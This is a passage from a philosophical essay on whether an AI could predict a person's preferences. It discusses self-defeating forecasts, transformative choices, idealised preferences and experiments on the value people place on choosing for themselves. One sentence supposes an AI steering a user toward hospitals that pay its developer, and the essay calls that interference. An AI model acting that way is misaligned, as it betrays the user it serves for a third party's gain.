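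Vavova does not conclude that she should ignore the figure. Smokers who know how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid trying to quit during a stressful month. If the AI told Ana that she would probably drop out of her medical training, she could use the warning in the same way.

A person can also misuse such a warning. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress a popular crowd. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do much more harm. Both versions of Pierre rely on the same forecast, but the first uses his weakness to get something he knows he shouldn't have, while the second tries to limit the harm it causes.

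### When the forecast changes the choice

So far, Ana's choice has matched the AI's prediction. But hearing a prediction can change what a person does. Suppose Ana hates being predictable and always does the opposite of what the AI announces. If it announces medicine, she chooses philosophy, and vice versa, so neither announcement would be correct, however much the AI knows about her.

The AI may do better if it announces a probability. Suppose she resists more as the AI sounds more confident, so that when it announces a probability p that she will choose medicine, her actual chance of choosing it becomes 0.9 − 0.6p.

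| Announced chance of medicine | Actual chance after she hears it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% |

To find the correct announcement, the AI sets the two chances equal:

p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625

Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because the announcement leads to exactly the chance announced. At least one must exist if the actual chance changes without sudden jumps as the announced chance changes. If the AI announces 0%, the actual chance cannot be lower, and if it announces 100%, the actual chance cannot be higher. So as the announced chance rises from 0% to 100%, the actual chance starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and at some point the two must be equal.

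In 1954, Herbert Simon used this kind of reasoning to show that a pollster could publish a correct election forecast even if voters reacted to it, for example by rallying to the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar result about economic forecasts that year. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

As people had worried, a forecaster that keeps correcting its forecast for the forecast's own effects may never settle on an answer. Suppose Ana's actual chance is 1 − p if the AI announces p. An AI that began with 90% would correct this to 10%, then back to 90%, and so on forever. But before announcing anything, it could work out the fixed point, where the forecast equals the actual chance, and announce 50%.

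The physicist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter that the theorem Simon used, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, does not apply to discrete things such as choices. He was right about yes-or-no forecasts, as the contrarian Ana shows, but his objection does not rule out a correct probability, because a chance can vary smoothly even when the choice cannot. The LessWrong forum discussion *fixed points and free will* adds that Brouwer's theorem can fail when a computer has to represent numbers as strings of digits. Rounding makes little difference in Ana's case, because if the AI announced 56%, the actual chance would be 56.4%.

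A more serious difficulty is that choices may plausibly change smoothly with the announced prediction among a million voters, but this is less plausible for one person whose response to each announcement the AI can predict perfectly. For example, Ana may be certain to choose philosophy if the AI announces at least a 50% chance that she will choose medicine, and certain to choose medicine if it announces a lower chance. Her actual chance of choosing medicine is then always either 100% or 0% and never matches the announcement. Even when a correct announcement exists, Ana learns much less from "56.25%" than she would from "medicine".

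Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about her and even if she does not choose at random. The case of the contrarian Ana supports only a narrower claim, that nobody can always *tell* her a correct prediction. The AI could say "philosophy" to her while correctly predicting, without telling her, that she will respond by choosing medicine. A perfect preference model is therefore still possible, but some of its forecasts may be correct only if the person does not hear them.

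Ana might instead be so impressed by the AI that she takes whichever job it names. Either announcement would then be correct, so the AI's accuracy would not show what she would have chosen if it had said nothing.

### What is left for Ana to decide

If the AI writes "medicine" on Monday and locks the note in a drawer, Ana still compares the jobs, worries, and makes up her mind just as she would have without the note. If she read it afterwards and found that the AI had been right, she would have no reason to think her week of deliberation had been a sham.

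Once the AI shows her the note, she might reasonably think that if she is going to find the case for medicine convincing, it is probably a good case, and look at it again. She might also rebel against the forecast, or stop thinking too soon. But the hospital is still waiting for her answer, and if she gives one, it is her decision, even if the forecast influenced it.

Ana's decision makes no difference only if the AI accepts the job for her on Thursday night and the acceptance is final. She is then like the patient with the genetic condition, because she can no longer affect which job she gets. The forecast that she would choose medicine on Friday does not come true, because she never makes that choice. At most, she would have chosen medicine if the AI had waited.

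Liu and Price make a similar point about tennis, where a player can appeal to the Hawk-Eye camera system. While the players wait for its ruling, someone could ask a phone to predict the result. However accurate the phone is, its answer does not count as a ruling unless the sport gives it that authority. An AI that accepts a job for Ana is acting as the umpire, and accuracy alone does not entitle it to do so. If she can still resign, her decision on Friday is whether to leave a job she never accepted.

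## Is there a preference to predict when the choice or reflection changes the person?

An AI could correctly predict that Ana will choose medicine without knowing whether she will be glad she did, because years of working in hospitals may change what she wants from a job. The difficulty is greater for choices that change people more than a new job does, such as whether to have a child, which Ana is also considering.

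### Choosing to become someone different

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You have talked to plenty of vampires, and they all recommend it. One is an old friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting. He says only vampires can understand the value of being one, but you wonder whether the bite has just changed what he wants.

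Paul thinks many real choices are like this, including having a child, joining the military and moving to a country with a very different culture. She calls an experience transformative if it both changes some of what a person cares about most and teaches her something she could learn only by having the experience, as a person who had never seen colour would learn something from a blue sky.

Paul thinks Ana can't decide whether to become a parent by comparing what her life would be like with and without a child, because she can't know what being a parent is like for her until she becomes one. The problem doesn't arise for people who decide without making that comparison, such as someone who has a child out of religious duty.

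Paul suggests that Ana ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this ignores nearly everything else that matters about having a child. He also points out that Paul's argument is about what people can know. If the value of parenthood to Ana were just the pleasure she would get from it, there could be a fact about that value even if she could not discover it. So Paul has not shown that there is nothing for an AI to predict.

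### Weighing present values against future ones

Pettigrew struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He proposes that people facing such choices treat themselves as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Each self assigns utilities to the possible outcomes, and the person takes a weighted average of these utilities.

In Pettigrew's main example, a woman can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now, but the job would probably make her value conformity more, and then it would suit her very well. She gives police work a utility of 3 today and would give it 10 after the change. Conservation work would not change her, so its utility would stay at 5. For simplicity, Pettigrew gives her past values no weight.

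| Weight on her present values | Police work | Conservation work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 | 5 | Police work |
| 80% | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 | 5 | Conservation work |

The recommended job changes when the weight on her present values passes 5/7, or about 71%. Even an AI that predicted all of her utilities correctly would therefore need that weight to recommend a job. Villiger argues that AI cannot supply it, because how much future preferences should count is a normative question. An AI might instead predict the weight she would choose herself, but she might favour her present values before police training and her new ones afterwards. Someone would still have to decide which choice counts.

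The future self's preferences should not get all the weight, even though that self has to live with the result. Pettigrew describes a woman who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk, so she should obviously wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap them for any other, so an AI could truthfully tell her that she will be glad she did not wait.

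Pettigrew also imagines a writer whose standards will rise if she finishes her novel. She would then think the book was not good enough and wish she had never written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will regret not having written a book that would have met them. Correctly predicting her regret doesn't help her choose, because she will regret either choice.

Past values raise a similar question. Another of his characters wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. When friends invite her to join a band, it is unclear whether her old dream should have any influence on her decision.

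### Aspiring to a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people often move from old values to new ones gradually and on purpose, a process she calls aspiration. Her best-known example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student cannot yet hear what is good about a symphony, so her present tastes do not justify the hours she spends listening. But she wants more than a good grade. She has a vague sense that the music is worth loving and hopes to understand it better, though for now she may have to reward herself with chocolate for staying awake.

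Love can change people gradually too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee with them is transformative. Similarly, Ana could look after her friends' children, notice what she enjoys about it, and begin to care about some of what parents care about before she has a child.

If an AI predicts that the music student will love Mahler in two years, it is predicting a preference she doesn't have today. But she already has the aim of coming to love music, which she can pursue well or badly. Pettigrew's average leaves out this aim because it treats her later love of music as one more set of utilities rather than as something she is trying to achieve.

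Aspiration doesn't remove Paul's problem. Looking after a friend's child for an afternoon is not much like being a parent, and people can aspire to things that turn out not to be worth caring about. The idea of aspiration also fits someone with an unplanned pregnancy less well than someone taking a music class.

### What other people's experience can tell her

Ana could ask parents how it turned out for them. Pettigrew suggests treating the value of parenthood to her as one more thing she is uncertain about, like the weather. Suppose 10% of parents give it a utility of 10, 60% give it 3 and 30% give it −12. If Ana has no other information, the expected utility of having a child is

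0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If life without a child has a utility of 0, she should not have a child. But if an AI finds that the proportions among people very similar to her are 20%, 70% and 10%, the expected utility of having a child is 2.9, and she should have one.

Villiger objects that the data for this calculation do not exist. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so if a mother says that parenthood was worth 50 to her, Ana cannot interpret the number, just as she could not interpret a temperature of 50 degrees without knowing whether it was in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can convert between those scales because we know the freezing and boiling points of water on each. To convert the mother's utilities to her own scale, Ana would need two such "anchors", and Villiger thinks there are none.

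Pettigrew explains why the best and worst outcomes a person can imagine are not natural anchors for that person's scale of value. If a man keeps thinking of more and more horrible tortures, the bottom of his scale drops each time and everything else moves up. He would then count as getting more and more value from a lemon ice cream, although nothing about the ice cream or his enjoyment of it had changed.

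Parents could instead rate their experience in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". Villiger accepts that an AI could predict such ratings, but points out that people may understand the words differently, that the steps between them may not be equal, and that liking an outcome is only part of valuing it.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure such as 2.9, but they do not make ratings worthless. If nearly everyone who resembled Ana said they had extremely disliked being a parent, she would have a strong reason to hesitate. She might learn more from comparisons. A father could say whether having a child improved his life more than falling in love did, and Ana may know how much she valued falling in love. Pettigrew uses comparisons of this kind to put one person's earlier and later utilities on the same scale. They are less reliable between two people, because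 love may have mattered more to the father than to Ana.

Another of Villiger's objections applies even to an AI that has read all of Ana's messages. Some bioethicists have proposed a similar system that would use unconscious patients' emails and social media posts to predict what treatment they would want. To predict Ana's values about parenthood from her data, the system needs a generalisation, such as that people who watch a lot of baby videos tend to value being parents. Villiger concludes that the system predicts either other people's values about parenthood or Ana's values about something else.

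This seems too strict. Villiger accepts that someone who has never eaten shellfish can rely on the finding that about 3% of people are allergic to it. That figure also comes from other people, and it is still evidence about what will happen to her. Pettigrew makes a similar reply to Paul, who thinks that people who decide from statistics are alienated from their choices and face "a future determined by Big Data". Pettigrew compares them with someone who adopts society's moral views because she lacks the courage to follow her own. Unlike that person, Ana would be trying to find out what she values when she consulted the statistics.

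The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose objection Pettigrew discusses, thinks such statistics do not give people knowledge. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but you do not know that a man you have just met has a 0.7% chance of dying, because he also belongs to narrower groups, such as 35-year-olds, with different death rates. A better AI could put Ana in a much narrower group, though there might always be a still narrower one with different statistics. Whether this matters depends on whether rational choice requires knowledge, as Moss believes, or only the best available estimate, which is often all people have.

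The evidence from ratings is therefore weak but real, and the evidence from choices is weaker. As Villiger points out, if people don't know which option is better for them, the fact that they choose one doesn't show that it is better. A perfect preference model that predicted Ana's decision to have a child would be predicting what she does when she has very little idea of what she is getting into.

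### What a better-informed Ana would want

A defender of the evidential view can reply that the AI should predict Ana's idealised preference, meaning what she would want after correcting her errors, learning the relevant facts and reflecting fully. Many philosophers have defended full-information theories like this. As Dorsey describes them, a person's good depends on what she would desire with full information or full experience, not on what she desires now. These theories handle Romeo's case well because he would not have wanted the poison if he had known Juliet was alive.

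In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI should follow these extrapolated wishes where they converge. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes combining all the reflective equilibria that humans might reach and giving the AI the values with the most coherent support among them. A person is in reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

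Yudkowsky's proposal allows for some disagreement but still needs a good deal of agreement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even one person's idealised selves may disagree with each other.

Romeo is an easy case because he knows what he wants and has one false belief. Ana's desires conflict, and facts alone may not resolve the conflict. Suppose one version of her learns everything there is to know, starting with a century on hospital wards, while another starts with a century of philosophy. They end up with the same information, but the first might prefer medicine and the second philosophy, because what each learned early affected how she responded to the rest.

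To say which version is right, we need a way to choose between methods of idealising Ana. We can't check which method gives the correct answer, because on this view nothing is correct until the idealisation is complete. We could use the method she favours now, but she may be torn about that as well, or favour a bad one. We could use the method an idealised Ana would favour, but that is circular.

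A method of reflection also cannot be justified just because the people it changes would approve of it afterward. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns generous readers into egoists. Its readers think it opened their eyes, while a generous person who has only heard about it may regard it as brainwashing. A fully informed person would presumably have read it, and it is hard to say whether she would then understand her values better or have lost them.

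Carlsmith concludes that Ana's possible selves are more like advisers than judges, and that she has to decide which of them to trust. This resembles the view that people partly create themselves through their decisions, except that Ana's decisions begin with how to reflect.

The argument shows only that idealised selves could disagree, and nobody can test whether they would. Carlsmith also grants that they would probably agree about a lot. None of Ana's plausible idealised selves would want to spend her life eating bricks, and they would probably all prefer either of her two jobs to selling cigarettes. She may well have idealised preferences about most things but none between medicine and philosophy.

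### Asking one new question at a time

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal people's goals, has proposed a more modest idealisation. People think about very few of their preferences at any moment, but a question from a friend or an item on television can bring others to mind. Armstrong suggests that an AI estimate how a person would react to a huge number of such prompts, without giving her any of them. Some would raise issues she has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

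He calls these "one-step hypotheticals". They concern what Ana would think on first meeting a new problem, not what she would think if she were far cleverer. Each prompt is short, and the AI treats it as the first she has received in, say, a week, so that earlier prompts have not changed her.

When a reader asked whether such questions would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up an answer, Armstrong said they would do a bit of both. He expects different wordings to produce contradictory answers, as they did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, but not random ones. The pattern in Ana's answers could show that she leans towards medicine whatever the wording, or only when the question mentions patients.

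One-step hypotheticals avoid the strangest results of full idealisation because they stay close to who Ana is. But this also means she can learn little from them about parenthood, since her answers reflect how she would judge it before it changed her. When her answers conflict, someone also has to decide how to combine them, and different reasonable methods may again give different results.

### If all the methods agreed

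Suppose that every reasonable way of idealising Ana led her to prefer medicine, whatever she learned first. Then there would be a fact about what she would want on reflection, independent of what she did on Friday. An AI might correctly predict it before she knew it. On a full-information theory, choosing philosophy would be a mistake even if she never regretted it. The evidential view would be right about this idealised preference, although her actual choices might be poor evidence of it.

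Every method might instead show that neither job is better. More information would then not help her make the choice.

Carlsmith thinks that Ana would not be bound by her idealised selves even if they all agreed on medicine. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and its values. A believer in full-information theories can reply that the idealised selves have already considered every objection Ana could raise. That gives her a strong reason to listen to them, but she could still refuse to become like them, just as a generous person might refuse to read the novel.

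## Do people value choosing for itself?

Suppose Ana has wanted to be a doctor since she was six, and no amount of learning or reflection would change her mind. An AI correctly predicts this and accepts a hospital's job offer for her. She gets the job she always wanted, but she may be annoyed that she didn't get to accept it herself.

In 2004, Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer argued that people get "procedural utility" from how a result comes about, as well as from the result itself. One of their examples was independence at work, which they thought makes people happier. Economists usually assume instead that the right to choose is worth having only because it gets people better results.

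The two benefits are easy to confuse because choosing often brings both. Suppose the wrong job would cost Ana 100 points of well-being, and that making the choice herself is worth 3 points to her whatever the result. If she would certainly choose correctly and the AI would pick the wrong job 5% of the time, keeping the choice is worth

0.05 × 100 + 3 = 8 points

If the AI never made a mistake, keeping the choice would still be worth 3 points.

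### The polite guest

Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that a rational person's choice can depend on who is choosing and on what else is available. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to a very comfortable chair, but he is too polite to take it himself. He would also take an apple from a basket of two, but not the last apple.

The guest fails Samuelson's test of consistency because he takes an apple when there are two but leaves the same apple when it is the only one. Yet he is not confused, and his tastes have not changed. An economist could make his choices consistent by describing the options more fully, as Thoma does for the coffee drinker, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. For the chair, the description would have to include who chose it, and the economist would then be accepting Sen's point that the guest cares who chooses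 as well as where he sits.

The guest would rather have someone else choose for him, but Ana wants to accept the job herself. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished three reasons people might want a result to depend on their own choice.

One reason people want to choose for themselves is that they often know best what they will like, as when they order dinner. This reason would not apply if an AI knew their tastes perfectly.

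Choices can also express something about the person who makes them. A man may want his anniversary present to show what he feels for his wife. If an AI buys the same necklace he would have picked, she gets no sign that he thought about her.

Finally, being allowed to choose can be a sign of a person's standing. Where adults normally choose their own careers, not letting Ana choose hers suggests that she is incompetent or counts for less than other people. It would not suggest this in a society where parents chose everyone's career. So whether an AI insults Ana by choosing her career depends partly on custom, which could change if many people let AI choose their jobs.

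### What people pay to stay in charge

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to measure how much people value control apart from its results. Suppose Lena can run a project herself or let an agent run it. Whoever is in charge picks one of two versions of the project and pays for the effort that raises its chance of success. Lena earns more from one version, and the agent earns more from the other. She has to name the lowest chance of success at which she would let the agent take over.

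Here are her payoffs in one of the ten games, in points.

| Who is in charge | Chance of success | Lena's payoff if it succeeds | Lena's payoff if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| The agent | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| The agent | 55% | 190 | 100 | 149.5 |

If Lena cares only about her average payoff, she should let the agent take over once he offers a 40% chance. If she holds out for 55%, she refuses offers that would earn her up to 13.5 points more on average.

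Lena might just dislike one gamble's risks more than the other's. To check this, Bartling and colleagues later asked participants to price both gambles, without telling them that the gambles came from their own earlier decisions. If control was worth nothing to them, the two prices should have been equal. Instead, the 69 participants in Lena's role priced the gambles with the agent in charge 16.7% higher on average, and 83% put a positive value on control.

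Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people overprice gambles with large prizes, but that does not explain the result, because the gambles with the agent in charge had the larger prize only about half the time. Their average payouts were also 7.1% higher, a difference that does not depend on anyone's pricing. Superstition does not explain the result either, because 91% of these participants would pay nothing to roll the dice that decided their winnings.

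Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the value of control. This suggests that control could be worth a lot in important decisions, although participants earned only about $80 each and nobody tested stakes as large as those in choosing a career. Control was worth more when the agent's interests were closer to the participant's own. People might therefore want to keep control even when an AI would act in their best interests.

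In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. To allow for overconfidence, they also asked participants to estimate their own and their partner's chances of success. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

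### Paying to choose when nothing is at stake

In those experiments, participants still had to judge how well someone else would do. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, avoided this by having people choose between options they liked equally. Each participant made ten choices between two lotteries. One always gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and 600 points otherwise. The other gave a 50% chance of a larger prize, which the researchers adjusted until they could estimate what size would make the participant like both lotteries equally.

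Participants then decided, at various prices, whether to choose between the two matched lotteries themselves or leave the choice to a stranger. Since they were indifferent between the lotteries, the stranger could not pick one they liked less. Anyone who cared only about the result should have refused to pay anything for the choice.

Of the 1,422 participants, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 19.1% put no value on choosing, and 27.1% were willing to pay *not* to choose. The average price was 5% of the lottery's value, or less than 7 pence, but the results were similar in a laboratory with higher stakes.

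Perhaps some participants had not made up their minds between the lotteries and paid to keep their options open. Freundt and colleagues reply that participants could think for as long as they liked before deciding whether to delegate, so they had no need to buy time. Those who kept the choice also picked each lottery about half the time. We would expect an even split if they were indifferent, but also if they found the lotteries hard to compare, as Ana does her jobs. Still, it is hard to believe that many of them were committing, in Chang's sense, to a lottery with a 75% chance of 1,600 points.

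When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger's decision, the average price people paid to choose for themselves fell by half. So people seem to have been paying partly to keep another person from choosing for them.

In *Preference for Control vs. Random Dictatorship* (Estache, Foucart and Georgalos, 2024), participants looked for the cheapest of four baskets of groceries and could bet on their own answer or a partner's. They bet on themselves 66% of the time, although their own estimates justified only 54%. Other participants could bet on their own answer or let a lottery pick one of the two answers with equal chances. They bet on themselves 52% of the time, about what their estimates justified. Estache and colleagues show that a fixed taste for control should have produced at least as large a gap in the lottery version. People may not mind giving up control as long as they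 keep a chance of getting their own way.

### Freedom, power and interference

A person who keeps a decision may enjoy deciding, enjoy affecting other people, or dislike having someone else decide for her. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) separated these motives in *Decision Rights*, using a card game played by 244 students. They define freedom as your own preferences determining what happens to you, power as your preferences determining what happens to someone else, and interference as someone else's preferences determining what happens to you.

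In each pair, the first player bid for the right to pick one of two cards. If his bid failed, the second player picked a card from another box without knowing which one was better for the first player. In some rounds, the second player earned 70 points whichever card the first player picked, so winning the right gave the first player no power over the second. In another version, the first player's box held only one card, which always gave him the higher payoff. Winning then gave him no freedom either, but it still protected him from the second player's choice.

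Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated that, after allowing for attitudes to risk, the right to decide was worth about 20% of the difference between the best and worst results. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the version of the experiment and the method of analysis. They found only weak evidence that people wanted freedom or power.

If this is what most people want from a decision right, they may lose less by delegating to a perfect preference model than to another person. When Ana's AI accepts the hospital job because she has always preferred medicine, her own preferences determine the result, so the AI is not interfering in Neri and Rommeswinkel's sense. It would be interfering if it favoured hospitals that paid its developer.

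### When the other chooser is an algorithm

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested whether people also pay to avoid handing their choices to a computer. Fifty participants repeatedly picked one of two coloured shapes, trying to win £10 or avoid losing it. The winning shapes were random, so participants were right half the time. They could then delegate each choice to an algorithm after seeing its accuracy and fee.

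Participants would have done best by delegating half of the choices, but they delegated only 29%. They kept the choice 47% of the time when the algorithm was the better bet, but delegated only 5% of the time when it was worse. In the rounds with prizes, their own picks earned £5 on average, but they became as willing to delegate as to choose only when the algorithm would earn them £8.15 after its fee. Overconfidence explains some of this gap, since they thought they were right 57% of the time. Allowing for that, they were giving up about £2.50 to choose for themselves. They gave up £3.53 in the rounds with losses, so the risk of a loss did not make them more willing to delegate.

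Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were paying for control, because they estimated quite accurately how often their decisions about delegating were the best ones. This is some evidence for the conclusion, but people can know that they are often wrong without knowing whether they delegate too little or too much.

Picking between meaningless shapes expresses nothing about a person, and letting a computer pick seems unlikely to insult anyone. So these participants valued choosing even where two of Scanlon's reasons for valuing it hardly applied.

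*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same participants could delegate to an AI and to a human. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may often be reluctance to give up control to anyone.

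People often keep some control even when they trust an AI. In 392 trials described in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people fully delegated only 12% of the time. Even when they trusted the AI highly, they rejected its help or insisted on checking its work 79% of the time. This is weak evidence that they valued control for itself, because checking is sensible if an AI might be wrong.

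In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, participants who preferred an AI that advised them over one that negotiated for them often said they wanted to stay "in control". But the researchers had not told them how well the AI performed, so they may have wanted control because they doubted the AI would negotiate well, not because they valued choosing for itself.

The results are mixed for more personal choices. The communication researcher Gabi Schaap ran three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic decisions. Participants cared about both how much say they kept and how much they stood to gain, and how they weighed the two depended on the kind of decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which covers work and everyday life, people often wanted an AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved or had the final say. Ana, for example, might let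 the AI compare contracts and draft her acceptance, as long as she sent it herself.

### When people would rather not choose

In Freundt and colleagues' study, 27% of participants paid to avoid a trivial choice, and on average they were willing to give up 9% of the lottery's value. Other people avoid a choice because they don't want to be responsible for it. Bartling and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher in which some people who could divide money fairly or unfairly passed the decision to someone else, even when there was no punishment to avoid.

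In 2009, Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar compared parents of newborn babies on life support in the United States, where parents usually decided whether to withdraw treatment, and in France, where doctors decided unless the parents objected. The American parents reported more distress about the decision. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the researchers also ran experiments with imaginary cases, in which people felt worse if they had made the decision themselves but were still reluctant to let someone else make it.

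People can want the right to decide even when using it makes them unhappy. This fits Scanlon's account, because parents might see making a decision for their child as part of being parents and still be tormented by having made it.

It is unclear whether an AI could spare parents from feeling responsible for withdrawing their child's treatment. If a doctor decides, the parents can tell themselves that they might have chosen otherwise. If an AI decides by correctly predicting their choice, they lose that comfort and may feel almost as responsible as if they had decided, without having had the chance to decide carefully.

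*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* notes that people have always given up some freedom of choice to families, employers and governments in return for security, and argues that there is as much evidence that choice can be undesirable as there is that people value it. This seems a fair warning against treating the control premium as universal, since a sizeable minority pay to avoid choosing even where most people pay to choose.

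### What a perfect prediction cannot supply

Nobody can directly test what people would pay to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a perfect model of their preferences, because no such model exists. Freundt and colleagues came closest, because their participants had no reason to fear that a stranger would pick a worse lottery for them. Most participants still paid to make the choice themselves.

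Choosing can have value even when the choice is perfectly predictable, because that value depends on who makes the choice, and a prediction does not change that. You may be certain that an old friend will phone to congratulate you on a new job, but you would still be disappointed if the call never came. Even if Ana's preference for medicine had been fixed since childhood, as the evidential view holds, accepting the job herself could still matter to her.

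How much of the value of choosing would survive depends on why she values it. If she only dislikes having other people's wishes determine her life, a faithful AI may take almost nothing from her. If she wants to feel in charge, the AI could give her an "accept" button that did nothing. Many of Johansson and colleagues' participants believed they had chosen a face they had rejected, so she might never notice that the button was fake. But if she wants to accept the job as an expression of what she cares about, or because adults are entitled to run their own lives, pressing the fake button would not achieve either aim, even if she enjoyed it.

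The experiments also suggest that this value is usually modest, and some economists doubt that paying to choose shows that choosing makes people better off. If Ana would gain 3 points from accepting the job herself but lose 10 from a week of worrying about it, she has a good reason to let the AI accept it for her. But she might not worry much about accepting a job she has wanted since she was six.

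## Can choices show what someone wants others to choose for them?

What people pay to make or avoid a choice may not show whether choosing makes them better off. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, explain why with Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she would feel terrible about leaving her friend with nothing when she could have shared, so she always splits the money equally. She would prefer that someone else decide and give her everything.

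Anyone who knew only Norma's choices would conclude that she likes equal splits, and would give her half. Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem. When Norma divides the money, she gets a share along with her feelings about having chosen, but when someone else divides it, she may get the same share with different feelings. She and the other person are therefore not choosing between the same things.

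Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers cannot separate a person's goals from her errors by her behaviour alone. But Norma makes no errors, because splitting the money is the best she can do given how guilty she would otherwise feel.

Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that "prefer" has two senses, one closely tied to choice and the other to welfare. On that view, Norma prefers the equal split in the first sense and having everything in the second, even though she would never choose to have everything.

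### Two people who make the same choices

Suppose the prize is $10, and compare Norma with Greta, who enjoys being generous. The numbers measure how well off each would be.

| Situation | Norma | Greta |
|---|---|---|
| She can choose, and splits the money | 5 | 12 |
| She can choose, and keeps everything | 2 | 9 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | 10 |

Both women split the money, and both are 3 points better off than if they had kept it. But we can't tell from their choices that Norma would be better off if someone gave her everything, while Greta would be better off making the choice herself.

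The general argument is short. Let U(X, x) be how well off a person is when she picks option x from menu X. Now add any number W(X) that depends on the menu but not on what she picks from it. For two options x and y on the same menu,

[U(X, x) + W(X)] − [U(X, y) + W(X)] = U(X, x) − U(X, y)

W(X) cancels out, so she makes the same choice from every menu as before. Greta's numbers are Norma's plus a W of 7 for the menu that allows sharing and 0 for the menu that doesn't. Since W could be anything, a person's choices don't limit how much better or worse off one menu makes her than another.

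*Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proves that any pattern of choices is compatible with any situation being the best one for the person. In its most extreme example, someone who always chooses cake over a painful early death might be happiest if death were her only option. We reject this because of common sense about people, not because of anything she chose.

The scores that developers infer from people's comparisons of chatbot answers have the same limitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the predicted comparisons. Each prompt is like a menu. The scores can show which of two answers to the same prompt a user prefers, but not whether she is better off with the answers to one prompt than with those to another.

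### Why not ask Norma whether she wants to choose?

Suppose we let Norma either divide the money herself or hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything. If she hands it over, she knows that she could have shared and that her friend will get nothing because of her. She would feel as guilty as if she had kept all the money herself, so handing over the decision is worth 2 to her, not 10. She therefore keeps the decision and splits the money, and we might wrongly conclude that she likes being in charge.

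Kőszegi and Rabin give a less generous example. Someone might live happily on a farm where nobody can smoke, but feel like a weakling for having decided to move there. So he never goes, even though he would be glad if circumstances had put him there.

One reply is that people feel less responsible when they only choose who will choose. Some people do seem to, such as those in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment who passed an awkward decision about money to someone else. If the feelings disappeared completely in such cases, asking people whether they wanted to choose would solve the problem. But Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for assuming that only the final choice affects how people feel. If choosing a dish affects how someone feels, choosing the restaurant probably does too. They also prove that offering people further choices about choices cannot test the assumption,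 because people may have feelings about those choices as well.

This affects the experiments that measure how much money people will give up for control. Bartling and colleagues found that participants gave up money rather than let an agent run their project. Some may have done so to avoid feeling guilty about shirking, or to feel proud of being in charge. If the researchers had assigned the project to the agent, participants would have had nothing to feel guilty about, though they might have resented it. So the experiments measure what people will pay to avoid *giving* control away, which could be more or less than what control would be worth to them if they never had it. The experiments are still good evidence about how often people will choose to delegate.

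### Estimating what feelings are worth

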